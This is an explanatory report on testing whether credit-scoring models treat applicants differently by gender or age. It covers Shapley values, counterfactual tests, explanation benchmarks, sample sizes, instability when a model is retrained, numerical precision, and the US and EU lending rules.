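SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, by Lundberg, tests Shapley values on simulated credit applications. Each of 10,000 applicants has four hidden qualities, such as income stability and spending restraint. Applicants default if the product of their four qualities is among the lowest 40%. The model's only inputs are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Women and men default equally often, so any gap between them in predicted risk is a mistake.

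Lundberg then distorted the women's records in known ways, trained a new model each time and divided the gap in predicted risk among the inputs.

| Built-in distortion | Women's predicted risk compared with men's | Inputs that account for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | None |
| Women's income under-reported | Higher | Reported income |
| Women's late payments under-reported | Lower | Late payments |
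| Women's defaults under-recorded | Same | None |
| Defaults under-recorded, and a shopping score added that is correlated with sex | Lower | Shopping score |
| As above, and women's job histories under-reported | About the same | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |
| As above, and sex added as an input | Lower | Sex and job history, in opposite directions |

The Shapley values identified the right input every time, including when two distortions cancelled out and the overall gap disappeared. Under-recording women's defaults had no effect by itself. The recorded default rate was 30% for women and 40% for men, but none of the four inputs carried useful information about sex, so the model could not learn the difference.

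The model could learn the false difference through the shopping score. The score averages 1 for women and 0 for men, with enough random noise that it explains about 28% of the variation in sex. By the formula in the previous section, the model should learn roughly 28% of the false difference from the score. Once sex itself became an input, the model could learn the whole difference, which fits the larger gap that Lundberg reports for the last row.

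Lundberg uses that last row to separate two kinds of error. The part of the gap that moved from the shopping score to sex came from false default records, and the part that stayed with job history came from false job histories. This works because women and men in the simulation are equally risky. In a real lender's data, the part attributed to sex would also include any genuine difference in repayment between women and men with the same inputs. Similarly, Lundberg warns that the Shapley values for reported income would look the same whether women's incomes were under-reported or truly lower.

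The model is also simpler than a neural network. Every tree in this XGBoost model splits on a single input, so the effects of the inputs on the log odds add up. The experiment is good evidence that Shapley values can locate a distortion in a model of this kind, but it does not test them on the interactions that make networks difficult to explain.

### Changing gender along with its consequences

*Simulating counterfactuals* (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023) tests a method that, unlike a flip test, also changes some of the variables that gender or ethnicity affects. The simulated applicants resemble those in German Credit. Income, savings, loan amount, housing, education, job type, length of employment and ethnicity directly affect default. Gender, age, marital status and number of children affect it only through other variables. Address has no effect on default but can reveal ethnicity.

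They trained three XGBoost models. The first could use every variable, the second everything except gender and ethnicity, and the third only the direct causes of default other than ethnicity. For 1,000 simulated applicants, they tried every combination of gender and ethnicity. They held the other direct causes of default fixed but let variables such as marital status change as the simulation's causal rules required. For each applicant, they recorded the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probability of default.

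| Result | All variables | Without gender and ethnicity | Direct causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no difference | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Applicants with a difference below 1 point | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Median difference | 0.03 points | 0.03 points | 0 |
| Largest difference | 57 points | 25 points | 0 |

A flip test would have given zero for the model without gender and ethnicity. This method found a difference of at least 1 point for 6% of applicants, including one with a difference of 25 points. The median difference was tiny, so an auditor who reported only the median would have missed the problem. The same could happen with a neural network, whose response to a proxy can also vary a lot between applicants.

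The perfect result for the last model is less informative, because the method holds all of that model's inputs fixed, so no difference could appear. It confirms that the software works. It also shows that, under this definition of fairness, the model could give women lower scores and still pass if women in the simulation earned less.

The researchers knew which variables each model could use, but not how much each model should respond to them. The test therefore shows that the method detects proxies, but not that 25 points is the right size. It also changes gender and ethnicity together, so gender's share of the effect is unknown. For a real lender, the auditor would have to supply the whole causal model. Karvanen and colleagues suggest trying several reasonable causal models and treating a failure under any of them as a sign that the scoring model is unfair.

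### Scoring explanations on German Credit

Agarwal and colleagues included German Credit in their benchmark. They trained a logistic regression, whose weights are known, and checked whether each method picked out the inputs with the largest weights. They also changed the inputs that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the prediction moved. They could use only this second test for a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, because no single list of weights describes the network.

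One of the methods, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and fits a linear model to their scores. The table shows the benchmark's averages.

| Method | Top inputs shared with the logistic regression's weights | Movement in the logistic regression's prediction | Movement in the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 2.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 2.6 points | 5.3 points |
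| LIME | 97% | 2.6 points | 5.6 points |
| SHAP | 17% | 2.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Gradient × input | 17% | 2.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Random ranking | 13% | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |

SHAP barely beats a random ranking in the first column, but it matches the best methods in the second and nearly leads in the third. The first column mostly reflects a difference in definitions. For a logistic regression, the gradient of z is the list of weights, so the gradient method is guaranteed a perfect result. The benchmark's version of integrated gradients also returns the weights, because it leaves out the usual multiplication by the inputs. SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value. An applicant whose age equals the reference value therefore gets a Shapley value of zero for age, however large the weight.

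Agarwal and colleagues present these results as identifying the limitations of existing methods. I think we learn more from them about which question each method answers. The weight on gender shows how a flip test would change z, while the Shapley value shows how the applicant differs from the reference.

Both models predicted poorly. The logistic regression classified 64.0% of the test loans correctly and the network 61.5%, while accepting every applicant would be correct for about 70% of the loans in the full dataset. An explanation can describe a poor model accurately, but these results may not carry over to a network that has learned more.

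### Newer benchmarks with neural networks

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small networks by hand in *XAI-Units* so that they would know exactly what each one does. In one network, the weight on one input depends on the value of another. Their example is a credit score in which how much salary matters depends on whether the client is "old" or "young".

Suppose each €1,000 of monthly salary adds 4 points to a young client's score and 6 to an old client's. An old client who earns €3,000 gets 18 points from salary. Compared with a young client with no salary, the Shapley values are 15 for salary and 3 for age. Gradient × input always gives 18 for salary here and had an error of zero, so the benchmark's right answer for salary must be 18. By that standard, the Shapley values are partly wrong. An auditor could reasonably disagree, because crediting all 18 points to salary would hide the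 6 points the client would lose if they were young instead of old.

The hand-built networks were more clearly useful for finding a software bug. One network had inputs that could not affect its predictions, but a popular library's version of DeepLIFT, a method related to integrated gradients, gave them large attributions. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error from 62.9 to zero. On a real lender's network, an auditor might have mistaken those attributions for real influence on the predictions.

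Results from hand-built networks do not always apply to trained ones. When one input cancelled another's effect, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.060 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that fewer gradients are exactly zero.

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained larger networks on simulated data with 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the outcome. The table shows the share of each method's attribution that went to the irrelevant inputs. Spreading attribution evenly across all 20 inputs would give the irrelevant ones 70% to 75%.

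| Method | Weighted sum | Non-linear rule | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

Katakam's own method, which filters each gradient to keep the patterns that are strong across the training data, performed best. SHAP gave about half of its attribution to irrelevant inputs when the outcome depended on interactions, which looks worrying for an auditor who wants to know whether gender matters.

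However, the right answers come from the rule that generated the data, and the networks may not have followed that rule. They classified every training example correctly even though the outcomes contained random noise, so they had memorised some of the noise. Irrelevant inputs can help a network tell training examples apart, so some of the attribution to those inputs may be accurate. A filter that removes accurate attribution would score better on this benchmark but hide behaviour that an auditor would want to know about, such as a credit network memorising borrowers partly by their gender.

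Katakam also compared the methods on the Taiwanese credit-card data by removing the inputs that each method ranked highest, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy. All five methods gave similar results, with average accuracy between 74.9% and 76.7% over the removals. But the original network was right only 77.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that every customer would pay (77.9%). Removing inputs could therefore lower its accuracy very little, so this test could hardly have separated a good method from a bad one.

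Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid the problem of memorised noise by taking the right answer from the trained network. They lower one input by a small step and record how much the output changes:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with input j one step lower)

For tables, they used a network with three inputs, each taking one of 101 evenly spaced values. Every altered row is therefore valid, and the answer remains correct even if the network is inaccurate. They found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested across images, time series and tables.

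This standard is effectively a flip test with a very small change, so, like a gradient, it does not suit a comparison between ages as far apart as 25 and 60. The tests of integrated gradients used a baseline of zero, so the method measured the change over the whole distance from zero to the applicant's value. It could measure that change correctly and still disagree with the benchmark.

### What agreement with repayment rates proves

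No benchmark can give the true influence of age or gender in a lender's own network. Agreement with repayment rates is not proof that the measured influence is correct, even if young borrowers default most often and the method finds that being young lowers the score. As recently as 2019, Cesaro and Cozman, in *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability*, could find no earlier study that compared measures of fairness with measures of feature importance.

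Suppose women's repayment rate is 12 points lower than men's, and their average score is also 12 points lower under both Model A and Model B. The simple concept vector described earlier gives −0.12 for both models, which matches the gap in repayment rates. The flip test gives −0.12 for Model A, which uses gender directly, and 0 for Model B. The zero is correct because Model B does not use gender, and its score gap comes from a proxy. Judging the methods by agreement with repayment rates would therefore favor the concept vector, even though the flip test is right about Model B.

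*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from the data alone, without access to the model, its gradients or existing Shapley values. This may help people who cannot query a lender's model. But if a method can produce a plausible pattern without the model, that pattern is weak evidence of what the model does. An auditor can test a method by applying it to a model that gives everyone the same score. Any influence it still measures comes from the data or the method.

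A mismatch is just as ambiguous. The method may be faulty, as with the software bug in DeepLIFT or the concept vectors from unrealistic rows. The repayment rates may be wrong, as they could be for women in German Credit because of its coding errors. Or the model may correctly rely on other variables. Lundberg's model had no gap when women's defaults were under-recorded, and the Shapley values correctly showed none.

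The correct influence of a trait can also be in the opposite direction from the overall difference in repayment between groups. In the Federal Reserve's credit records, older people repaid more reliably overall, but among people whose accounts were equally old, the younger ones probably did better. A model with both age and account history as inputs could therefore be right to give a younger applicant a slightly higher score than an older one with the same history. An auditor who expected the influence of age to follow the overall default rates would think the method had the sign wrong.

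A model can be fair or unfair whether or not it matches the recorded rates. It can match them because it learned from a lender that accepted only the safest women, or because it uses gender when it should not. It can differ from them because it treats women and men with the same finances alike, or because it overestimates women's risk. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs to know how the lender selected its borrowers, how gender influences the score, and whether women and men with the same score repay equally often.

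An auditor who can query the lender's network can at least test the method on it by adding a known penalty. If the auditor subtracts 0.5 from z whenever the application records a woman, the flip test result should fall by exactly 0.5 for every applicant. If 40% of the comparison group are women, a woman's Shapley value for gender, computed on z with independent draws, should fall by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the auditor penalizes part-time work instead, both gender results should stay the same as they were without a penalty, but a measure of indirect influence should change.

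Adding a penalty to the network's output keeps the real relationships between the lender's variables, which most simulations lack. But it does not test concept vectors properly, because the penalty bypasses the hidden layers. To test concept vectors, the auditor would have to change the outcomes in the training data and retrain the network, as Pendyala and Choi did to produce different gender gaps.

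## How results vary with the model, the sample and the data

An audit's result can change from a pass to a failure, even if the lender's policy stays the same, because the auditor draws a different sample of loans, receives a retrained network, or runs the same network on another computer. Some of these changes affect the result far more than others. With the small public datasets used in much of this research, the choice of sample alone can determine whether the network passes.

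### How many loans an audit needs

Several studies of German Credit test their models on about 300 of its 1,000 loans. If the test set has the same mix as the full data, it contains 93 people coded as women and 207 coded as men. The standard error of the gap between their bad rates, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √[r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = √[0.3 × 0.7 × (1/93 + 1/207)] ≈ 0.057

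where r is the overall bad rate and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. By the usual 5% standard, a gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 11.2 points here. The gap in the full dataset is 7.5 points, so an auditor with 300 loans would usually miss it.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real gap. The table gives the power for a lender whose borrowers have the same bad rates and mix of groups as those in German Credit.

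| Loans in the test set | Smallest significant gender gap | Chance of detecting the 7.5-point gender gap | Smallest significant age gap | Chance of detecting the 14.9-point age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11.2 points | 26% | 13.2 points | 60% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 points | 66% | 7.2 points | 98% |
| 3,000 | 3.5 points | 98% | 4.2 points | over 99% |

Small samples also exaggerate the gaps they do reveal. With 300 loans, a gender gap must be at least 11.2 points to be significant, which is about one and a half times the real gap. Tests of equal opportunity have even less data because they use only the borrowers who repaid, about 60 women and 150 men. If the model accepts 85% of them, the difference in acceptance rates must exceed 10.7 points to be significant.

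A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. If the 300 loans showed a gap of 7.5 points, the 95% interval would run from about −4 to +19 points. That range includes zero but also gaps much larger than 7.5 points, so the auditor cannot conclude that women and men repay equally often. To support that claim, the whole interval would have to fall within a margin chosen in advance, such as 5 points either way.

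Hurlin and colleagues recommend formal tests over fixed rules such as the four-fifths ratio because the tests account for sampling error. Larger samples reduce this error, but halving it takes four times as many loans. A larger sample also doesn't correct unreliable gender codes or supply the missing data on rejected applicants.

Direct influence is much easier to measure with little data. A flip test on one application has no sampling error, because the auditor scores the same person twice with the same network. The auditor needs a sample only to measure how the effect varies between applicants.

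### A small change in the training settings

Hyperparameters are settings that the lender fixes before training, such as the number of layers in a network or the maximum depth of a decision tree. To see how much they matter, Hurlin and colleagues compared their decision tree for German Credit with the second version, which they used to demonstrate their fairness plot. Neither tree had gender as an input. For both, they tried random combinations of settings and kept the one that predicted best on held-out parts of the data. Only the ranges they searched differed.

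| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth searched | 1 to 29 | 1 to 9 |
| Fewest borrowers needed to split a group | 2 to 9 | 2 to 59 |
| Fewest borrowers in a final group | 1 to 19 | 1 to 59 |
| Loans classified correctly | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| AUC | 0.887 | 0.839 |
| p-value for statistical parity | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The first tree passed all six fairness tests, while the second failed nearly all of them. A lender could reasonably have used either one. The second tree's p-value implies a gap in acceptance rates of about 6 percentage points. If the first tree accepted a similar share of borrowers, its gap was a little under 2 percentage points.

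Two models may treat women alike even if one passes and the other fails, since one result may fall just inside the limit and the other just outside it. The auditor should test the difference between the two models' gaps directly, using the borrowers on whom the models disagree.

Hurlin and colleagues also trained 891 trees with a wider range of settings. Of these, 33 failed statistical parity and had an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92. This confirms that a model with respectable accuracy can fail, but it doesn't show that failures are common, since 891 tests would produce about 45 false alarms on average.

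The experiment used only trees. Networks have more settings to choose, including the size of each layer and the length of training, so a lender has at least as many ways to change the result by accident. A lender can also easily search for a network that passes the test. If it tries 50 networks and submits the one with the smallest gap, that gap will probably be larger on new applicants. Testing the chosen network on loans that weren't used in the search avoids this problem.

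### What changes when a lender retrains a network

Training a network twice with the same settings and data usually gives two different networks, because training starts from random weights. Zhang and Chu (2026) measured this effect in *Same Model, Different People*, using a network with two hidden layers that predicts whether lenders approved Californian mortgage applications. Retraining it from a different random start changed 3.6% of its 69,370 test decisions. Across this and three other tasks, retraining moved gaps between groups by up to 5.9 points and changed 6 of 60 audit verdicts, such as whether a gap was statistically significant.

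Explanations can change even when the scores barely do. Suppose a lender records both "works part-time" and "works under 30 hours a week", and the two columns are almost identical. One network might subtract 30 points for the first and give no weight to the second, while a retrained network does the reverse. Nearly every applicant gets the same score from both networks, but the most important variable is different.

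For a linear model with two standardised inputs, there is a limit to how precisely the data can separate their weights:

Var(β̂ⱼ − β̂ₖ) ≥ 2σ² / [n × (1 − ρ)]

Here β̂ⱼ and β̂ₖ are the estimated weights, σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, n is the number of loans and ρ is the correlation between the inputs. This minimum variance is ten times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0, and a hundred times as large at 0.99.

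*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this familiar problem into a theorem about rankings of inputs by importance. It defines three properties that an auditor might want from a ranking:

- It is *faithful* if it puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same when the lender retrains the model.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties.

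No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if retraining can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose age matters more than length of credit history in one network, but less in a retrained network. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say age. A stable ranking must then put age first for the retrained network too. But a faithful ranking must put length of credit history first for that network, which is a contradiction.

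The researchers prove that retraining can reverse the order of two correlated inputs when the inputs play interchangeable roles in the data and the training method has no built-in preference between them. Each order is then equally likely. Switching to Shapley values with conditional draws does not help if the two inputs have equal effects on the outcome and symmetric positions in the causal graph. The researchers verified the proof with the proof-checking software Lean.

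When the inputs are not interchangeable, the share of retrained models with the less common order is approximately

reversal rate = Φ(−Δ / σ)

where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two inputs, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average difference is zero, the rate is 50%. If it equals one standard deviation, the rate is 16%, and at two standard deviations it is about 2%.

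### When a proxy audit becomes a coin flip

The theorem matters for audits that rank inputs by importance to find proxies. Suppose an auditor objects if an applicant's zip code ranks above income, and the two inputs are strongly correlated. If they are equally important on average, the auditor will object to about half of the networks the lender could have trained. Two auditors who examined separately trained networks would disagree about half the time.

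The paper's stated condition for this result includes even pairs whose average importance differs by a full standard deviation. By the formula above, only 16% of models reverse the order of such a pair, so "coin flip" is a fair description only for pairs close to equal in importance.

The problem affects the ranking of variables, but not everything an auditor might measure. In the example with two columns for part-time work, the penalty moves from one column to the other, but part-time workers lose 30 points either way and the gap between women and men hardly changes. An auditor can avoid the problem by measuring the combined influence of correlated variables instead of ranking them against each other.

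In the experiment with neural networks, the researchers used medical data to train 20 networks to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, which form 435 pairs. The reversal rate was above 10% for 87% of the pairs, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Software only approximates Shapley values for a network, so the researchers also repeated the calculation 20 times for one fixed network. Only 11% of pairs then had a reversal rate above 10%, and a larger comparison sample reduced this to 4%, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

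Some of the instability may have come from the data, which the researchers also split differently for each model. When they trained every XGBoost model on the same records and used one test set, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. They don't report the same check for the networks.

The credit experiments used tree models, and the results varied widely:

- In German Credit, 47 of the 190 pairs of inputs were unstable. The order of job type and having a telephone reversed in 40% of a small set of five models.
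- In the Taiwanese data, monthly bills had correlations of up to 0.95. The average reversal rate for correlated pairs was only 4%, but it reached 16% for two of the bills.
- In 32,581 LendingClub loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important.

The LendingClub result shows that correlation between two inputs makes a ranking unreliable only if they also have similar importance. This is encouraging for audits of age, since credit history is often the strongest proxy for age.

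Explanations for individual applicants can be less stable than overall rankings. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, the researchers trained 25 models and looked at 6,602 rejected applicants. For 43% of them, the main reason for the rejection depended on which model the lender used.

### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to train about 25 models, average each input's importance across them, and report a tie if two averages are too close to separate. The auditor can check this with

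Z = |average difference| / (s / √M)

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Suppose that across 25 networks, credit history has an average importance 0.4 points higher than age, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Z is then 0.4 / (2/5) = 1. This is below 1.96, so the auditor should report a tie.

Averaging 25 models is not always enough. The paper estimates the number of networks needed to bring the reversal rate of the averages down to 5% as M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ², which gives 68 in this example. For the least stable pair of tumour measurements, averages of 25 models still reversed 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so there was only one average to examine.

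The method also averages the absolute sizes of the Shapley values, which hides whether an input raises or lowers the score. For example, 25 networks that penalise young applicants would look the same as 25 that favour them. An auditor who wants to know whether being under 25 counts against applicants should also average the signed difference between age groups.

An average over retrained networks can misstate how the lender's own network treats applicants. Suppose the lender's network takes 5 points off for women, while 24 retrained versions take off nothing. The average penalty across all 25 is 0.2 points, but every woman who applies still loses 5. A flip test on the lender's network would show the 5-point penalty regardless of how the retrained versions behave. *The Attribution Impossibility* acknowledges this limit, noting that one fixed model has a reproducible ranking.

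Auditors who want to know how a network treats applicants should examine the deployed network. Averaging results over several training runs helps with other questions, such as whether the lender's next version will rely on the same variables, or whether a pattern comes from the data or from a single training run.

### Running the same network with different arithmetic

A network with fixed weights can give slightly different scores on different computers because the computers round numbers differently. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. TF32, a faster format on NVIDIA chips, rounds the numbers in each multiplication to about three. Rounding can change a decision only if it shifts the score by at least the distance between the score and the threshold.

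To measure how often this happens, Zhang and Chu kept the mortgage network, the applications and the threshold fixed, changed the arithmetic, and compared the decisions with those from very precise 64-bit arithmetic. The last row of the table repeats the effect of retraining for comparison.

| Change to the mortgage network | Decisions changed, out of 69,370 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 0 |
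| TF32 on three NVIDIA chips | 1 on each |
| Faster default setting on an Apple chip | 6 |
| BF16, a 16-bit format | 15 |
| 8-bit formats | 53 to 514 |
| Retraining from a different random start | 2,503 |

Zhang and Chu checked whether gaps were below 5 points, whether they were statistically significant, whether groups passed the four-fifths rule, and how models ranked. Most of these verdicts did not change. Across their tabular models and four tasks, changing only the arithmetic altered none of the 144 verdicts. The 16-bit and 8-bit formats, which also round the network's weights, altered 20, of which 10 were model rankings and none involved the four-fifths rule.

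Apart from rankings, only one conclusion changed for the mortgage network, about racial differences in how often it approved applications that lenders had approved. The difference was not significant with 64-bit arithmetic but became significant with every 16-bit and 8-bit format. The test always compared the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and rounding changed which group had the highest rate. When Zhang and Chu kept the original pair of groups, the difference was never significant. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the groups in advance.

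Rounding to lower-precision formats mainly affected pass-or-fail verdicts that the sample had left uncertain. Across the neural networks, logistic regressions and small language model in the study, it changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the 5-point limit and none of the other 43. These counts apply to the thresholds that Zhang and Chu fixed in advance, and a later test at a different threshold produced an exception.

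The mortgage data record whether a lender approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid. The audit covered race, ethnicity and sex but not age, though there is no obvious reason why rounding would affect an age audit much more than this one, unless many young applicants have scores very close to the threshold. Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor choose the hardware and precision settings before scoring anyone, so that a lender can't pick settings that produce a pass.

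### Changes in applicants and repayment

The outcome gap can also change when the applicants change, even if the network stays the same. If the share of women who work part-time rises from 50% to 60%, the gap under Model B grows from 12 to 15 points, but the flip test for gender still gives zero.

If the lender retrains the network in the meantime, the two effects can hide each other. Suppose the new network takes off 20 points for part-time work instead of 30:

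| Gap in average score | Earlier applicants | Later applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 12 points | 15 points |
| Retrained network | 8 points | 10 points |

Scoring both sets of applicants with both networks shows that retraining narrowed the gap while the change in applicants widened it. An auditor who compared only the earlier gap of 12 points with the later gap of 10 would conclude that little had changed. The fuller comparison is possible only if the lender keeps its old networks and application data.

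Repayment rates can change even when the mix of applicants does not. Suppose Model B was accurate when the lender built it, so that 50% of part-time workers and 80% of full-time workers repaid. Better job security then raises the part-time rate to 65%. Women now repay 72.5% of the time on average, but their average score is still 0.65. Men repay 78.5% of the time, and their average score is still 0.77. The scores are therefore 7.5 points too low for women and 1.5 points too low for men. Comparing women and men with the same score would not reveal this error, because part-time workers of both sexes still repay equally often. The auditor has to compare the scores with actual repayment rates.

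Lenders often count defaults over a year, so evidence that depends on defaults arrives late. The mix of applicants and their scores are available immediately and can give an earlier warning. Zhang and Chu also cite a method by Liu, Cao and Shen (2026) that bounds how far a population can shift before an outside audit's conclusion stops holding.

Rankings of inputs may be especially hard to compare over time. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a simulation in which a model was retrained 50 times, with 5% more noise added to the data each time. The correlation between the new and original rankings fell from 1 to 0.18 by the 31st round, then rose to 0.42 by the last. Real applicant data does not change by accumulating random noise, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly a lender's rankings would drift.

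With records from a single year, an auditor cannot separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a particular generation. If young workers lost their jobs in a recession, a network trained on loans from that period could learn a penalty for being under 25 and later apply it to people who were still at school during the recession. To distinguish the two effects, the auditor would need repayment records for the same age bands from several years.

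## Legal rules and audits of real lenders

Whether a measured influence is unlawful depends on the country, the attribute and how the influence reaches the score. An American lender may subtract points from an applicant for being 22 but not for being a woman. American federal rules on indirect influence became much looser in July 2026, while European law still restricts it, at least for gender.

### Sex and age under Regulation B

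The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned discrimination in American lending since the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* contains the rules on scoring and official comments on how to apply them.

American lenders may not consider an applicant's sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, even when gender differences predict repayment. A flip test directly checks whether a model uses the applicant's sex. Lenders must also judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards, so they could not use the many models trained on the German and Taiwanese data that take marital status as an input.

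The rules for age are looser. A lender may use age in a "demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system, roughly one that the lender built from repayment records with accepted statistical methods and keeps checking. The main limit is that the system may not count an age of 62 or older against an applicant. If it awards points for age, these applicants must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. Applicants under 25 have no such protection, although they had the highest bad rates in both German Credit and the Romanian loans.

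To test a network against this limit, the auditor has to compare each older applicant's score with the highest score the same person would get at any younger age, not with the average. The earlier applicant would score 0.62 at age 25, 0.74 at 45 and 0.70 at 70. The network penalizes this person for being 70, because they would score 0.04 higher at 45. Comparing their score at 70 with the average of the two younger scores, 0.68, would miss this penalty.

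The CFPB wrote its comments with scorecards in mind, where everyone of the same age gets the same points. In a neural network, being 70 can help one applicant and hurt another. The rule refers to the age of "an elderly applicant", which suggests a test for each person, but one comment refers to elderly applicants "as a class", which suggests an average. An auditor should probably report both the average effect and the share of older applicants who lose points.

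Regulation B also explicitly restricts the use of some possible proxies. A lender may not mark applicants down because their only earnings come from part-time work. Model B, which deducts 30 points for part-time work, would probably break this rule even though it ignores gender. A flip test on gender would miss the violation, but changing the recorded employment to full-time while holding income fixed would reveal it. A lender also may not consider whether a telephone listing is in the applicant's name. German Credit contains almost exactly that variable, and it was one of the possible explanations for the gender gap in Hurlin and colleagues' decision tree.

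### Unequal effects after the 2026 rule change

For almost 50 years, Regulation B also covered policies that did not mention a protected attribute. The earlier wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), applied an "effects test" from two 1970s Supreme Court employment cases. Under this standard, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability, a policy could be illegal if it disproportionately hurt a protected group and the lender had no legitimate business reason for it. Plaintiffs could therefore bring a case based on an outcome gap, but the gap alone did not prove a violation.

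The wording dated from 1977 and hardly changed until 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The CFPB proposed its change that November and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the change, and adopted the rule as proposed. Since 21 July, Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The CFPB will also stop using statistical analyses of disparate impact to enforce the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

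A neutral variable can still break the rules if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a protected group. This is hard to apply to a neural network, which can learn to use a proxy that nobody at the lender wanted. In the earlier example, a network without gender as an input learned a 6-point penalty for part-time work only because more part-time workers were women. An auditor can measure how far a variable works as a proxy, but would need other evidence to prove intention, such as the lender's notes on why it chose the variable.

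The change may not last. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer was reporting for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs. They argue that discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-based products. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

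States can also make their own rules. New Jersey has adopted one on disparate impact, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

This objection has some merit. A lender could close a gender gap by adding points for women, but a flip test would then detect direct influence, which Regulation B bans. However, Hurlin and colleagues showed with two decision trees that models with similar accuracy can have different gaps even if neither uses gender. A lender can choose the model with the smaller gap and still give every applicant a score that ignores gender. Making that choice requires looking at gender, and opponents of disparate impact could object to that too.

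### European rules on credit scoring

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* treats a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk even if another company makes the lending decision, but not systems that only value collateral, personalise marketing or monitor existing loans. An auditor who examines only the high-risk system could therefore miss a gap that begins earlier, for example with marketing that reaches fewer women.

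Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, came into force on 27 July. It delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, as the trade association Leaseurope confirms. The Act sets no maximum outcome gap, so companies will have to look for bias without a pass-fail threshold.

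Other laws limit the scores themselves. Haipola notes in a 2019 master's thesis that the EU's equal-treatment directives differ in which attributes and areas of life they cover. The gender directive on goods and services applies to lending. It bans direct discrimination and neutral practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. The directive that covers age applies to employment but not to loans.

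The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) bans discrimination in consumer credit on every ground listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including sex and age. Lenders may still offer different conditions if these are "duly justified by objective criteria". A lender could argue that the higher default rate of young borrowers is such a criterion, and the wording does not settle whether a group's record is enough to justify worse terms for one of its members.

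Article 18 of the same directive makes that argument harder to defend because it requires lenders to assess each consumer's creditworthiness thoroughly before agreeing a loan. According to the European Parliament's summary, the assessment must use relevant and accurate information about the person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A score based mostly on age and gender would not meet that standard.

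### Which measurement answers which legal question

| Legal question | Where it matters | Measurement | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score use gender? | US and EU | Flip test for gender | Whether other inputs stand in for gender |
| Does the score count being 62 or older against an applicant? | US | Each older applicant's score at every plausible age under 62 | Whether the limit applies to each person or to the average |
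| Did the lender use a proxy on purpose? | US | How much of the variable's weight comes from its link with gender or age | The lender's intention |
| Does a model without gender put women at a disadvantage? | EU, and American states with their own rules | Outcome gap, then the variables behind it | Whether the lender has a good enough reason |
| Does a variable behind the gap have a business justification? | EU, and American states with their own rules | Whether the variable predicts repayment equally well among women and among men | Which reasons a court will accept |

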